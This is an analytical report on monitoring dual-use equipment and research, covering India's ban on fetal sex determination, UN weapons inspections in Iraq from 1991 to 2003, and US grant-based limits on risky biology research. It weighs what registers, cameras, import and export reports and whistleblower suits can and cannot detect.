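The ban may also have moved some of the harm to later in girls' lives. A summary by One Health Trust (2014), a research organisation, describes a later study by Nandi that again found more female births and no significant effect on girls' infant mortality relative to boys'. Dasgupta and Sharma note, however, that he found a small increase when he compared children of the same mother. Their own study of around two million children found that the ban widened the gap between girls' and boys' deaths in the first month and the first year. Sharma describes later results in which child mortality rose by 25%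 in families with a firstborn girl relative to families with a firstborn boy. She found no wider gap between sons and daughters within those families. The parents had kept trying for a son, which left fewer resources for each child.

Schooling shows a similar pattern. Girls in states with the new ban became 3.5 percentage points less likely than boys to finish Grade 12. *Unwanted daughters* (2022), the published version of Rastogi and Sharma's schooling paper, adds that girls' attainment did not change and that the gap grew because boys' attainment rose. A count of births therefore overstates how far the law changed the way families treat daughters, though this does not mean that the girls would have been better off unborn.

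### The latest sex ratio at birth

India's official sources give slightly different figures for the sex ratio at birth. The Sample Registration System, a large continuing survey, found 918 girls per 1,000 boys in 2022–24, according to NDTV. The civil register, which counts registered births, showed 917 for 2024, according to Vision IAS's *Over 99% of births, deaths registered in 2024* (2026), a summary for students preparing for civil service exams. Factly's *CRS 2023 Reveals Fragile Progress in India’s Sex Ratio at Birth* gives the register's 2023 figure as 928. New India Samachar (2026), a government magazine, reports a rise from 918 in 2014–15 to 930 in 2023–24.

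All of these figures are below the natural ratio. They also differ by about as much as the ban's estimated effect, so a change of ten points from one year to the next is weak evidence about the law. For example, if parents register boys more promptly than girls, better registration will look like a fall in sex selection.

In 2015 the government also launched Beti Bachao Beti Padhao ("Save Girls, Educate Girls"), a media campaign to persuade parents to value daughters, along with stricter policing of the ban. Sharma reports that the programme increased female births and narrowed the gap in infant deaths. Because the advertising and the policing began together, it is hard to say how much each contributed.

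The figures can change quickly, as they have in Haryana, a northern state with a long history of skewed sex ratios at birth. Its ratio rose from 876 in 2015 to 923 in 2019, slipped to 910 in 2024 and returned to 923 in 2025. In Hindustan Times' *Haryana’s sex ratio jumps to 923, highest in 5 years*, the state's top health official credits a crackdown on abortion pills and a scheme in which health workers follow pregnant women who already have a daughter. Neither measure involves ultrasound machines. By June 2026 the ratio had fallen to 900, according to Hindustan Times' *Haryana’s sex ratio at birth dips below 900 in 11 districts*. One health official blamed waning interest within the department, although the figure often recovers in the second half of the year.

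### Few cases, and a lot of paperwork

*Stopping female feticide in India* (Tabaie, 2017) quotes a review finding that 22 of India's 35 states and territories had reported no violations by 2006, ten years after the law took effect. From 2023 to 2025, states recorded only 184 cases of someone communicating the sex of a fetus, according to *Gujarat accounts for 15.2 pc of India's foetal sex communication cases* (Kshatriya, 2026). In 2025 alone, Haryana registered about 520,000 births, with 923 girls for every 1,000 boys. With the same number of boys and a ratio of 950, it would have had roughly 7,300 more girls. A single case may involve a doctor with hundreds of clients, so the number of cases can't be compared with the shortfall of girls to get a detection rate, but most violations clearly go unrecorded.

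A recorded case often does not lead to a conviction. Hindustan Times' *Punjab’s sex ratio hits 5-year low, dropping to 921* reports that several people accused under the Act in Punjab, some more than once, have yet to be convicted, and that most get bail and go back to work. Jasbir Aulakh, a gynaecologist and former district chief health officer, told the newspaper that a state legislator threatened him after he raided a diagnostic centre and caught it violating the Act, and that he was then transferred because of the raid.

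Officials also make little use of the information they collect. Government auditors have found offices that received Form Fs and did not read them. When inspectors do look at the forms, they tend to focus on whether they are complete. This is understandable, because a blank box is lasting evidence that will hold up in court, while telling a patient the sex of her fetus aloud leaves no record.

A clinic flagged for faulty forms can therefore be less likely than average to be breaking the ban. Suppose 10% of clinics reveal the sex of fetuses, and inspectors find faulty forms at 10% of those clinics but at 20% of the others, because the offenders take more care. A clinic with faulty forms would then have only about a 5% chance of being an offender, down from 10% before the inspection. Nobody has measured these rates, but a doctor who is committing a crime has a strong reason to keep his forms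 in order.

Officials could learn more from the forms by matching them to births. Suppose a clinic's patients who already have a daughter go on to have 610 girls per 1,000 boys, as at the Delhi hospital. An official would need about 165 births to have an 80% chance of telling that apart from the natural ratio, if he accepts a 5% chance of wrongly flagging a clinic with normal births. With thousands of clinics to check, there would still be many false alarms, and some of the flagged clinics would be honest ones whose patients had learned the sex elsewhere. But the check would at least point inspectors towards clinics whose patients had unusually few girls.

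### The silent observer

Officials in Kolhapur, a district of Maharashtra with an especially low ratio of girls to boys, tried to monitor scans more directly. Around 2010 they required clinics to submit Form F online and to fit each ultrasound machine with a "silent observer", a recorder that stores the scan images. An inspector could compare the recordings with the forms. A recording without a form would reveal an undeclared scan, and the images might show that an operator had looked for the fetus's sex when the scan's stated purpose gave no reason to. Some proposals to control AI chips include similar monitoring devices.

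Radiologists challenged the requirement in the Bombay High Court, arguing in part that it invaded patients' privacy. The court upheld it in 2011. It noted that the recordings would stay with the machine instead of going to a central server, and that officials would open them with the doctor in charge present. It also held that the right to privacy could give way to the prevention of sex-selective abortion.

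The recorder makes it harder to hide a scan, but it cannot detect someone revealing the sex with a nod or a word in the corridor. The images are also ambiguous evidence of a violation, because an ordinary check of the anatomy can show the sex. The recorder works only on machines that the authorities know about, so a doctor who wants to break the law has a reason to keep a second machine without a recorder.

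Kolhapur's officials credited the device with improving the district's ratio, but they were running a broader campaign at the same time, and no controlled study seems to have separated the two effects. Maharashtra had the first ban and the first recorders, yet NDTV reports that it had only 899 girls per 1,000 boys at birth in 2022–24, among the bottom five states. That was up from an earlier figure of 876, and the ratio might have been lower without the controls. A fair test would be to fit recorders at randomly chosen clinics and compare the sex ratio of their patients' later births with that at other clinics.

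### Anaesthetists who cannot get a machine

The register includes ultrasound machines that are never used on pregnant women. This mattered less in 1994, when, as Tabaie notes, anaesthetists rarely used ultrasound. Now anaesthetists routinely use it to guide a needle to a nerve or a large vein, and intensive care doctors use it to examine hearts and lungs, so both have to register.

In 2016, Tabaie's department surveyed senior anaesthetists at eight teaching hospitals in Punjab. All eight knew about the Act, but none could explain the rules that applied to them. Only two of the departments were certified to use ultrasound. A third department had a machine in its operating theatres without the certificate, which broke the law for reasons unrelated to fetal sex. One anaesthetist described waiting nearly two years for a machine because of the registration process.

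The survey covered only eight hospitals in one state and did not measure harm to patients. But it describes a problem that the usual count of false alarms would leave out. If the paperwork deters a hospital from buying a scanner, its patients go without one, and inspectors have nothing to flag.

Exempting anaesthetists and cardiologists from registration could create a loophole, because many scanners have several uses and a machine bought for an operating theatre could be used illegally to determine the sex of a fetus. Regulators could instead speed up registration without exempting anyone, or exempt only probes that produce poor images of a fetus.

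### Portable machines and blood tests

The register works best when an ultrasound machine is large, expensive and fixed to one address. Portable machines had reached remote villages by the 1990s, and some newer ones fit in a pocket and use a phone as the screen. India restricts where doctors may use portable machines, but an inspector who visits a registered clinic will not find a machine that its owner has taken to somebody's house. The Hindustan Times reports that police in Punjab have failed to trace where illegal operators get their portable machines.

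Blood tests are harder to monitor because they don't need an ultrasound machine. A pregnant woman's blood contains fragments of DNA from the pregnancy, and a laboratory can check them for pieces of a Y chromosome, which indicate a boy. The test works by about the tenth week. A nurse can draw the sample almost anywhere and send it to a laboratory in another country, which can email the result.

Using a prenatal blood test to learn the sex of a fetus is illegal in India, and Indian laboratories that offer prenatal tests must register. But the ultrasound register doesn't cover blood tests, and a foreign laboratory has no reason to send Indian officials a form. Dasgupta and Sharma expected cheap blood tests to be even harder to monitor than scans. An early result also allows the woman to end the pregnancy with pills at home, so there is one less chance for someone to notice.

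The register is therefore likely to cover a smaller share of fetal sex tests as blood tests get cheaper, while it burdens the owners of a growing number of lawful machines. Officials would not detect this change by counting registered machines and completed forms. They might see it in the sex ratio, but only after the children were born.

### Whether to repeal the ban

Some doctors want to abolish the system, complaining that the law treats mistakes on forms as crimes and holds doctors responsible for what families want. India's federation of obstetricians took the first complaint to the Supreme Court, which rejected it in 2019. The court held that the ban could not be enforced without complete records, so a blank form was more than a clerical error. That reasoning is fair if somebody reads the forms, but much weaker if they sit unread in a district office.

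In 2024 the president of the Indian Medical Association, R. V. Asokan, proposed letting doctors tell parents the sex and then tracking each pregnancy to make sure that girls are born. Maneka Gandhi, then minister for women and children, had suggested something similar in 2016. Tracking pregnancies would cover sex-selective abortions no matter how the parents learned the sex, including from a blood test. Some evidence from China supports this approach. A study that Dasgupta and Sharma cite found that punishing the providers of sex tests had little impact there, while closely monitoring women who were having a second child did more to prevent sex-selective abortions.

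The main objection is the harm this would do to women. At Haryana's 2025 sex ratio at birth, about 14 in every 1,000 pregnancies would be ending because the fetus was female. Miscarriage is far more common, so most of the women officials questioned about a lost pregnancy would have done nothing wrong. Haryana narrows the group by following women who already have a daughter, because they are more likely to abort a female fetus, but officials would still question many who had miscarried. Others would have had a lawful abortion for reasons unrelated to the fetus's sex, and Dasgupta and Sharma warn that bans of this kind already make safe abortions harder to get.

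Repeal would also lose whatever the current law achieves. If the studies of its effects are right, the ban led to more births of girls even with weak enforcement, mostly in families too poor to get around it. Telling every parent the sex of the fetus would give those families the information for free, and the state would then have to stop each sex-selective abortion individually.

The Supreme Court has shown no interest in repealing the ban. In June 2026 it called for strict enforcement and observed that sex selection was continuing even though the sex ratio had improved (Shrivastava 2026, *Patriarchal Preference For Male Child Continues*).

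## UN monitoring of dual-use equipment in Iraq, 1991 to 2003

After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council made disarmament a term of the ceasefire. Resolution 687 prohibited Iraq from having chemical or biological weapons, ballistic missiles with a range above 150 kilometres, or material that it could use in a nuclear weapon. The IAEA took on the nuclear part, and the Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) for the rest. In 1999 the Council replaced UNSCOM with a similar body called UNMOVIC.

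The inspectors had to find and destroy the weapons Iraq already had, and then make sure that it did not build more. The second task took them to breweries, pesticide plants, universities and hospitals. UNMOVIC's *Iraq's Procurement Activities*, a chapter of the inspectors' own history, describes how Iraq bought supplies for chemical weapons through a state oil company. Iraq took most of its equipment for producing biological agents from civilian facilities that had acquired it lawfully. As with India's ultrasound machines, inspectors could tell from the equipment what its owner could do, but not what it was for. With missiles, even the finished product could be legal, because Iraq was allowed to build missiles with ranges of up to 150 kilometres. The inspectors conceded in UNSCOM's *Disarmament* (1999) that no technical boundary separates these from longer-range ones.

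Iraq's dependence on imports helped the inspectors because its purchases left records with sellers, shippers and banks outside the country, where the government could not destroy them. By 1990 more than 200 foreign suppliers had provided critical equipment and materials for Iraq's weapons programmes, and about 95% of the ingredients for its chemical agents came from abroad.

### Declarations, tags and cameras

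The Council approved a monitoring plan in October 1991, but Iraq refused to recognise it for two years, so the full system started only in 1994. Iraq had to declare its listed dual-use equipment every six months. Teams of experts then carried out baseline inspections, recording what each site could make and deciding how often to return and whether to install cameras. UNSCOM's report of January 1999 gives the size the system had reached:

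| Area | Sites on the list | Tagged dual-use items | Cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missiles | about 80 | 38 | 74 |
| Chemical | 166 | 833 | 30 |
| Biological | over 250 | 1,334 | some, no total given |

Some sites were on more than one list. The biological list was the longest because a small room with simple equipment can be enough to make a biological agent.

A tag was a tamper-proof label that identified one machine, so an inspector could confirm that it was still where Iraq said it was. Iraq had to give 30 days' notice before moving tagged chemical equipment. UNSCOM accepted most proposed moves and rejected a few that would have given Iraq a plant it could use for weapons without any changes.

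Inspectors also tagged Iraq's permitted missiles to detect any attempt to extend their range. They checked up to 10% of them at a time, no more than three times a year, but they gave Iraq the list of selected missiles ten days ahead and let it choose where to present them. Even if every selection were random, an altered missile would have only a 61% chance of being picked at least once in three years. UNSCOM estimated that finding a small number of altered missiles could take three years.

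In the missile factories, the inspectors concentrated on about 50 "check points", stages that critical parts had to pass through before missile assembly. By watching one machine, they could estimate how many missiles a whole factory might produce. This gave good coverage for little effort, provided that Iraq had no second machine elsewhere.

Most of the check points had cameras. According to UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned*, Iraq often avoided using a machine once a camera was pointing at it. That keeps the machine out of a weapons programme, but it doesn't show inspectors whether the work has moved elsewhere. Sunlight blinded some cameras, dust covered lenses, and power cuts left rooms dark at night. Iraq also occasionally manipulated the cameras, according to the CIA's 2002 paper *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs*.

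Automatic samplers at 15 chemical sites collected air for inspectors to test. UNMOVIC later concluded that inspectors should have taken more samples of all kinds, and earlier. Inspectors found traces of the nerve agent VX on Iraqi production equipment only in 1997, and they did not thoroughly test some warhead fragments until six years after first checking them. Samples from 1991 tested positive for the strain of anthrax in Iraq's weapons programme only after laboratories had learned to analyse material that contained disinfectant, so a negative result in 1991 had been almost no evidence that anthrax was absent.

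The monitoring produced a lot of paperwork, with each set of missile declarations running to about 1,000 pages. UNMOVIC admits that inspectors collected much information "just in case" and never used it. Most resident inspectors came on three-month tours, and the average chemical inspector needed two of those months to learn how Iraq's industry was organised. According to *The Ongoing Monitoring System*, which appears to be an Iraqi account, replies to requests to move equipment often came too late and caused economic losses.

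### Comparing the buyer's report with the seller's

Iraq wrote its own declarations and had already filed false ones. In March 1996 the Security Council unanimously adopted resolution 1051, which added reporting by other states. A joint unit of UNSCOM and the IAEA would receive information from every state that sold listed goods to Iraq, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Approves Export/Import Monitoring Mechanism* (1996).

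Before a sale, the exporter's government and Iraq separately notified the joint unit. Inspectors examined the goods at the border or a customs depot, again after the buyer had installed them, and then on repeat visits. Governments also had to report any attempt they learned of to evade the system. Inspectors could destroy any imported item they found that nobody had reported and Iraq could not explain.

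If only the seller reports a shipment, inspectors have an obvious reason to visit the buyer. If only Iraq reports it, that suggests the exporting country is not enforcing its own rules. When the two reports agree, inspectors know where to find the equipment but still have to check what Iraq is using it for.

Comparing the two lists can also give a rough estimate of how many shipments are missing from both. Suppose that exporting governments report 80 shipments and Iraq reports 60, with 48 appearing on both lists. Iraq has then reported 48 of the exporters' 80 shipments, or 60%. If it reports 60% of all shipments, there must have been 100. The two lists together contain only 92, so about eight are missing from both. The method, which is similar to one biologists use to estimate fish populations, assumes that a shipment missing from one list is no more likely to be missing from the other. Smuggling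 breaks that assumption because the buyer and seller agree to keep quiet, so the true number missing would be higher than eight.

Packaging that inspectors found in Iraq carried the name of a company that had supplied material for growing bacteria, and the company told them what it had sold and how much. The inspectors used these figures to press Iraq into admitting in 1995 that it had run an offensive biological weapons programme. Other suppliers' records revealed dozens of pieces of chemical equipment that Iraq had not declared. Iraq knew that the inspectors had some of this information but not how much, so it sometimes named suppliers they had never heard of, presumably to avoid being caught leaving something out.

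UNMOVIC (2006) judged that the import and export monitoring had provided "a high degree of confidence" that Iraq was not diverting the monitored goods. However, the system never had to handle normal trade, because UN sanctions blocked most imports and the inspectors mainly dealt with goods for humanitarian aid. Even then, some governments could not tell from the lists what to report. UNSCOM wanted to make clear that it did not need notices about listed chemicals in soap, paint and cosmetics. If sanctions had ended, the number of reports would have risen sharply, including reports about harmless goods.

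### What the inspectors found and missed

UNSCOM repeatedly found equipment that Iraq had not declared, and in the biological area it found whole undeclared sites. In early 1996 its inspectors found a pilot plant for making a missile propellant at a site that was not on their list. They also established that Iraq had imported banned gyroscopes, suitable for long-range missiles, in 1995. In 1997 they supervised the destruction of 197 pieces of glass equipment from Iraq's main chemical weapons plant, which Iraq had kept in shipping containers and moved around Baghdad until 1996. Tags and cameras could not have revealed any of these things, because inspectors could only use them to monitor equipment they already knew about.

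The biggest correction came after Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the head of Iraq's military industries, defected to Jordan in August 1995. Iraq then handed over a large cache of documents. UNSCOM concluded that Iraq had "very substantially misled" it for four years and withdrew favourable findings that it had based on Iraq's declarations. One secret project had involved converting anti-aircraft missiles to hit ground targets. UNSCOM knew that Iraq had tried to convert these missiles before the ban, but in 1994 it had decided not to tag them, out of respect for Iraq's security concerns, and it did so only in 1996.

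By 1999 UNSCOM was fairly confident that it could monitor what Iraq had declared. It did not expect to detect design work or small-scale prototypes, even at sites on its list, because staff there would have time to remove the evidence before inspectors arrived. It also could not count on finding banned imports that Iraq stored without reporting. It described biological weapons inspections as "at best a deterrent" at the sites they covered.

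### The years without inspectors

The inspectors left in December 1998, shortly before the United States and Britain bombed Iraq, and Iraq did not let them return for almost four years. Between 27 November 2002 and 18 March 2003, UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites, including 88 that no UN inspector had visited before. It found that a new missile, the Al Samoud 2, could fly further than 150 kilometres. Iraq had declared a range of 149 kilometres for an earlier version. Iraq began destroying its stock of Al Samoud 2 missiles in March.

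The United States and its allies invaded later that month, partly on the grounds that Iraq had kept its banned weapons. The CIA had stated in its 2002 *Key Judgments* that Iraq used its industry "to maintain a stockpile" and had enlarged it in some areas. The Iraq Survey Group, the US-led team that searched the country after the invasion, reported in 2004 that there was no such stockpile. In 1991, Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons and begun to let its nuclear programme decay. The group found only a small number of old chemical munitions, but also work on missiles that would have exceeded the range limit. It believed that Saddam Hussein wanted to revive his weapons programmes once sanctions ended.

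The group's report describes many purchases that would have looked suspicious on a list. Its chapter *Regime Finance and Procurement* describes an offer to supply Iraq with laboratory equipment, including a centrifuge and a DNA analyser. Both were on the UN's monitoring lists and would have required inspection, but much of the equipment in the offer was the kind that ordinary molecular biologists use.

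The inspectors deserve some credit for the state of the programmes, but it is hard to say how much. According to UNMOVIC, once monitoring was fully working, Iraq took up banned missile work only between 1999 and 2002, when the inspectors were away. This slightly overstates the case, given the missile gyroscopes found in 1995. Hussein Kamel and other senior Iraqis told inspectors that their presence had been a deterrent. UNSCOM also supervised the destruction of Iraq's declared chemical weapons, which took about three years. But Iraq had destroyed its undeclared ones on its own three years before inspectors began tagging equipment, and it did not build a new stockpile after the inspectors left. Sanctions, the threat of attack and the prospect of the inspectors' return may all have contributed to Iraq's not rebuilding.

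Iraq destroyed weapons in secret, leaving gaps in the records that equipment monitoring could not close. In 1998 inspectors found an air force document showing that Iraq had used about 6,000 fewer chemical bombs in the 1980s than it had declared. Two years later, Nextgov's *Iraq foils high-tech weapons inspections* (2000) cited a CIA report that treated this discrepancy as a possible hidden stockpile of up to 6,000 chemical weapons.

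By then Iraq could do little to prove that it had disarmed. It had filed reports showing no violations while it was hiding weapons, so another such report was weak evidence that the weapons were gone. UNMOVIC later judged that much of what Iraq declared after 1995 was accurate. But a false declaration could have looked much the same, and Iraq had blown up or buried the best physical evidence of its disarmament without UN witnesses.

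### The aluminium tubes

In 2001 Iraq tried to buy 60,000 high-strength aluminium tubes from a manufacturer in China, and Jordanian authorities seized a shipment on its way to Iraq. The tubes were on the UN's lists because similar ones can serve as the spinning parts of centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Everyone accepted that Iraq had ordered the tubes, but they disagreed about what it wanted them for.

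The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency believed the tubes were for centrifuges, citing the strength of the metal, the strict specifications, and Iraq's secrecy in buying them. The Department of Energy, which employed the government's own centrifuge experts, thought the tubes were poorly suited to enrichment and matched the body of an 81-millimetre artillery rocket that Iraq already made. The State Department's intelligence bureau agreed. The CIA's published paper said "most intelligence specialists" favoured centrifuges while "some" favoured conventional weapons. It described the disagreement by how many specialists were on each side, without mentioning that the centrifuge experts were in the minority. In February 2003 Colin Powell, the US Secretary of State, presented the tubes to the Security Council as evidence of a nuclear programme, although he acknowledged the dispute.

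The secrecy was poor evidence of the tubes' purpose, because sanctions also prohibited Iraq from importing parts for ordinary rockets. The strict specifications seemed to be stronger evidence, since some analysts could not see why anyone would want such precise tubes for a cheap rocket.

The IAEA's inspectors visited the rocket factory, interviewed engineers, took samples, and collected design documents, purchase records and committee minutes, from which they learned why the engineers had changed the specifications over time. On 7 March 2003 the agency's director, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq wanted the tubes for anything except rockets, and that Iraq was highly unlikely to have managed the redesign needed to use them in centrifuges. The invasion began less than two weeks later. In 2004 the Iraq Survey Group also concluded that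 the tubes were most likely meant for rockets.

Much of the disagreement was about the false-alarm rate, which here means the chance that Iraq would place an order like this without a secret centrifuge programme. Suppose an analyst starts with a 20% chance that Iraq has such a programme, and thinks the order would be 60% likely if it did. If he puts the false-alarm rate at 5%, the order raises his estimate to 75%. If he knows about the rocket factory and puts the rate at 40%, his estimate rises only to 27%, even though the order matches the UN's list in both cases.

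In July 2004 the US Senate Intelligence Committee concluded that the evidence available before the war had indicated that the tubes were for rockets. In March 2005 a presidential commission blamed the misjudgement of Iraq's nuclear programme chiefly on the failure to analyse the tubes correctly. It criticised the CIA for its handling of the technical evidence, and the Army's specialists in foreign ground weapons for wrongly advising that the tubes were unsuitable for rockets. IAEA inspectors had seen tubes of the same size at an Iraqi rocket factory in 1996, so a record of their non-nuclear, and possibly lawful, use had existed for years.

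### Export reports under the Additional Protocol

Before the Gulf War, the IAEA regularly inspected the nuclear material that Iraq declared but did not know that Iraq was also running a secret enrichment programme. The agency could account correctly for the declared material and still miss the programme. Partly in response, its board in May 1997 approved the Model Additional Protocol, a standard agreement that gives inspectors more information and access. About 140 countries have since brought a version of it into force.

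A country with an Additional Protocol must report its exports of specified nuclear equipment to the IAEA every three months. Each report gives the type and quantity of equipment, the date of export and where the buyer intends to use it. An importing country that also has a protocol must confirm the exporter's report if the agency asks. Many countries are therefore subject to the comparison of exporters' and importers' accounts that resolution 1051 imposed only on Iraq.

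Agency analysts check whether the exports fit what else they know about the buyer. Enrichment equipment going to a country that has declared no enrichment would need an explanation, while a replacement part for a known reactor probably would not. Analysts also look at satellite images, scientific publications and the country's description of its nuclear activities. If something doesn't fit, the agency asks the country to explain, and it can request a visit to the place where the equipment is supposed to be, normally with 24 hours' notice. Inspectors may take samples there. The protocol bars the agency from verifying the reports "mechanistically or systematically", so most exports do not lead to a visit.

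The export list covers equipment especially designed or prepared for nuclear use, which limits reports of harmless exports but leaves out most dual-use goods. A sale of ordinary high-strength aluminium tubes would not normally have to appear in these reports, even if the buyer secretly planned to use them in a centrifuge.

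## US biology research limits enforced through grants

Microbiology laboratories own much the same equipment whatever they study, so the US government could not tell from an equipment list like the one in Iraq which laboratories are making a virus more dangerous. The government relies mainly on the terms of its research grants. A university that takes federal money for biology agrees not to do certain experiments, or to ask first, and can lose the money if it breaks the agreement.

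Some statutes apply regardless of who funds the research. Developing a biological weapon is a crime, and anyone who holds one of several dozen listed pathogens and toxins must register with the Federal Select Agent Program. But no general statute limits research that could make other organisms more dangerous.

### Rules for grantees since 1976

In the early 1970s scientists learned to combine DNA from different species, and some worried they might create a new disease. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, issued guidelines on this "recombinant" DNA in June 1976. The guidelines barred grantees from a short list of experiments, including the deliberate release of altered organisms into the environment, and set safety precautions for the rest.

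NIH could impose rules quickly through grants because it already funded much of the research and could set conditions on its money, within some constitutional limits, without waiting for Congress. It could also relax its guidelines as it learned more, which is harder to do with a statute. Congress considered several bills in 1977 and 1978 that would have extended the guidelines to industry, but none passed. Many scientists lobbied against them, and the early fears faded as the work went on without an accident.

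Private companies said they would follow the guidelines voluntarily, and in 1980 NIH set up a procedure for reviewing their plans while protecting trade secrets. The companies had reasons to cooperate, such as avoiding lawsuits and local opposition. Cambridge, Massachusetts, had made the guidelines binding on everyone in the city in 1977. But NIH had no grants to withhold from the companies, and it knew only what they chose to tell it.

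The guidelines are still a term of NIH grants. If an institution receives any NIH support for recombinant DNA research, the guidelines cover all such research there, including projects with other funding. Institutions must register a biosafety committee and report violations and significant accidents within 30 days, according to NIH's comparison of the current and proposed rules (2026). NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes replacing the guidelines with a policy that covers all biohazards and is less strict for low-risk research. Institutions would need NIH to approve a written assurance of compliance every four years. Comments closed on 19 October 2026.

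### The funding pause of 2014 to 2017

Gain-of-function research alters an organism so that it gains some ability. Most of it is harmless, and the dispute is about the small part that could make a pathogen deadlier or more contagious. Supporters say this work helps predict how viruses will evolve and design vaccines, while critics fear that an accident could start a pandemic.

In 2014 federal laboratories had several safety failures, including forgotten vials of smallpox found on the NIH campus. On 17 October the government paused funding for research that it expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous to mammals. The pause stopped 21 projects, but NIH later exempted 10 of them, five on influenza and five on MERS.

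NIH could find these projects in its own files because the researchers had described them in grant applications. That search would have missed a researcher who had drifted into riskier work without telling NIH. The government also asked privately funded researchers to pause, but they did not have to answer.

The pause ended on 19 December 2017, when the health department introduced a review of each risky proposal before it could receive funding. A committee weighed the risks and benefits of projects that NIH and other agencies referred to it. By early 2023 it had reviewed only a handful, which could mean either that very few proposals met the definition or that the agencies were reading the definition narrowly.

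### EcoHealth Alliance and the Wuhan laboratory

EcoHealth Alliance was a New York non-profit that studied diseases spread from animals to people. In 2014 NIH gave it a grant to study bat coronaviruses, and over five years EcoHealth passed about $600,000 of the money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China.

In 2016 NIH asked EcoHealth whether the pause covered some of the planned work. EcoHealth argued that it did not, and NIH accepted this, with one condition that EcoHealth had helped to word. If an altered virus grew more than ten times as well as the original strain, EcoHealth had to stop the experiments and tell NIH immediately. The Wuhan institute would get the results first, so NIH depended on the institute to tell EcoHealth, and on EcoHealth to recognise what the results meant and report them to NIH.

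EcoHealth's report on the fifth year of the grant was due in September 2019, but NIH received it in August 2021. That October, NIH told Congress that the report described a result EcoHealth should have disclosed immediately. NIH added that the viruses in the experiments were too distantly related to the virus that causes COVID-19 to have been its source.

EcoHealth disputed this, saying that it had included the relevant data in its April 2018 report and that nobody at NIH had objected. It also said that the measurements did not show the kind of growth the condition described, and that the difference between the viruses had been temporary. It blamed the late report on NIH's online system, which it said had locked it out. NIH later said it had found no evidence of a lockout.

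If EcoHealth was right about the 2018 report, NIH had the data for three years without noticing a problem. If NIH was right, EcoHealth failed to apply a rule it had helped to write. In either case, NIH missed the simplest warning, an overdue report, which it could have noticed without understanding any virology.

In November 2021 NIH asked EcoHealth for the Wuhan laboratory's notebooks and electronic files. EcoHealth did not have copies and forwarded the request to the institute, which never supplied them. NIH had a contractual right to the records but could not enter a laboratory in China to get them. It ended the institute's share of the grant in August 2022, and the health department barred the institute from federal funding for ten years in 2023. By then the United States had no funding left to withhold as pressure for the records.

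In January 2023, the health department's inspector general published an audit of three grants to EcoHealth worth about $8 million. The inspector general found that EcoHealth had not monitored the Wuhan institute properly and had claimed $89,171 in costs that the rules did not allow, about 1% of the money. The audit also found that NIH had failed to follow up on the missing report for nearly two years and had terminated the grant in April 2020 without following its own procedures.

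NIH restarted the grant in May 2023 with stricter conditions. A year later the health department suspended EcoHealth from all federal funding, citing the late report, the undisclosed result and the missing notebooks. EcoHealth said it strongly disagreed and would contest the allegations. In January 2025 the department barred EcoHealth and its former president, Peter Daszak, from federal funding for five years.

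EcoHealth depended heavily on federal money, which gave the government considerable leverage. But the government penalized it more than four and a half years after the report was due, and only after a pandemic had begun in the city where EcoHealth's partner worked. A grantee with an overdue report and a partner in a city not linked to a pandemic could reasonably have expected no response.

### Certification and penalties under order 14292

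The Biden administration had written a stricter policy for risky research, due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* notes that institutions had already prepared for it. On 5 May, President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace it. His executive order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025), also told them to suspend federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research" until a new policy was ready.

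The order also requires new terms in every federal contract or grant for life-science research. Recipients must certify that they do not "operate, participate in, or fund" dangerous gain-of-function research, or certain other risky research in foreign countries, that breaks the government's policies. This could cover work that somebody else pays for, but the wording is ambiguous and may apply only to research abroad. A recipient that violates the order may lose its current funding immediately and be ineligible for new federal life-science grants for up to five years. A researcher's violation may also count as the employer's.

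The recipient must also agree that compliance is "material" to the government's decision to pay, which brings in the False Claims Act.

### How the False Claims Act lets insiders sue

The False Claims Act, which dates from 1863, punishes people who knowingly make false claims for federal money. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth. A false statement in support of a claim counts only if it is material, meaning it could influence the decision to pay. The new grant term is meant to settle the question of materiality in advance.

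A university that loses a grant normally loses only the money it has not yet received. If it falsely certified that it met the grant's conditions, it can owe three times the government's loss under the False Claims Act, plus a penalty for each claim. Courts have sometimes treated the whole grant as the loss, so a false certification on a $2 million grant could cost $6 million before penalties.

The Act also lets a private person sue on the government's behalf. A laboratory technician, for example, could file a complaint, which stays secret while the Justice Department investigates and decides whether to take over the case. A technician whose case succeeds usually receives 15% to 25% of the money recovered if the department took over the case, and 25% to 30% if it did not. In the $6 million case, that would be between $900,000 and $1.8 million. The Act forbids employers to retaliate.

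Duke University paid $112.5 million in 2019 to settle a suit over faked research data in federal grant applications and reports. A former employee brought the suit and received $33.75 million. NIH's reviewers had seen only the applications and reports, while people in the laboratory could compare the reported results with the work behind them.

This makes the certificate more useful for monitoring, because everyone in the laboratory has a financial reason to check it. If ten people know about a violation and each has an independent 5% chance of reporting it, there is a 40% chance that at least one will. In practice the chances are not independent, because people who work together may share loyalties or a fear of losing their careers. A lone researcher has no colleagues who could report him, and somebody at a foreign partner such as the Wuhan institute would face much greater risks by reporting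 a violation than an American technician would.

Proving a case may be hard. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court held that the government cannot make a requirement material just by calling it material. If an agency knows about a violation and keeps paying, that is strong evidence that the violation did not matter to it. A grantee in EcoHealth's position could point out that NIH restarted the grant in 2023, when it already knew about the late report and the missing notebooks.

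A fraud case also requires the certificate to be false, which depends on what counts as dangerous research. The order covers work that "could result in significant societal consequences". Competent virologists could disagree about whether a project meets that description, and a fraud case against a scientist who honestly judged that it did not would be weak.

### What agencies had issued by late 2026

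The order set deadlines of 90, 120 and 180 days for its main tasks, and agencies missed all three:

| Task | Deadline | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| New rules on buying synthetic DNA | 3 August 2025 | Issued 5 November 2026 |
| New policy on dangerous research | 2 September 2025 | Issued 20 July 2026 |
| Strategy for research without federal money | 1 November 2025 | Still with a working group in July 2026 |

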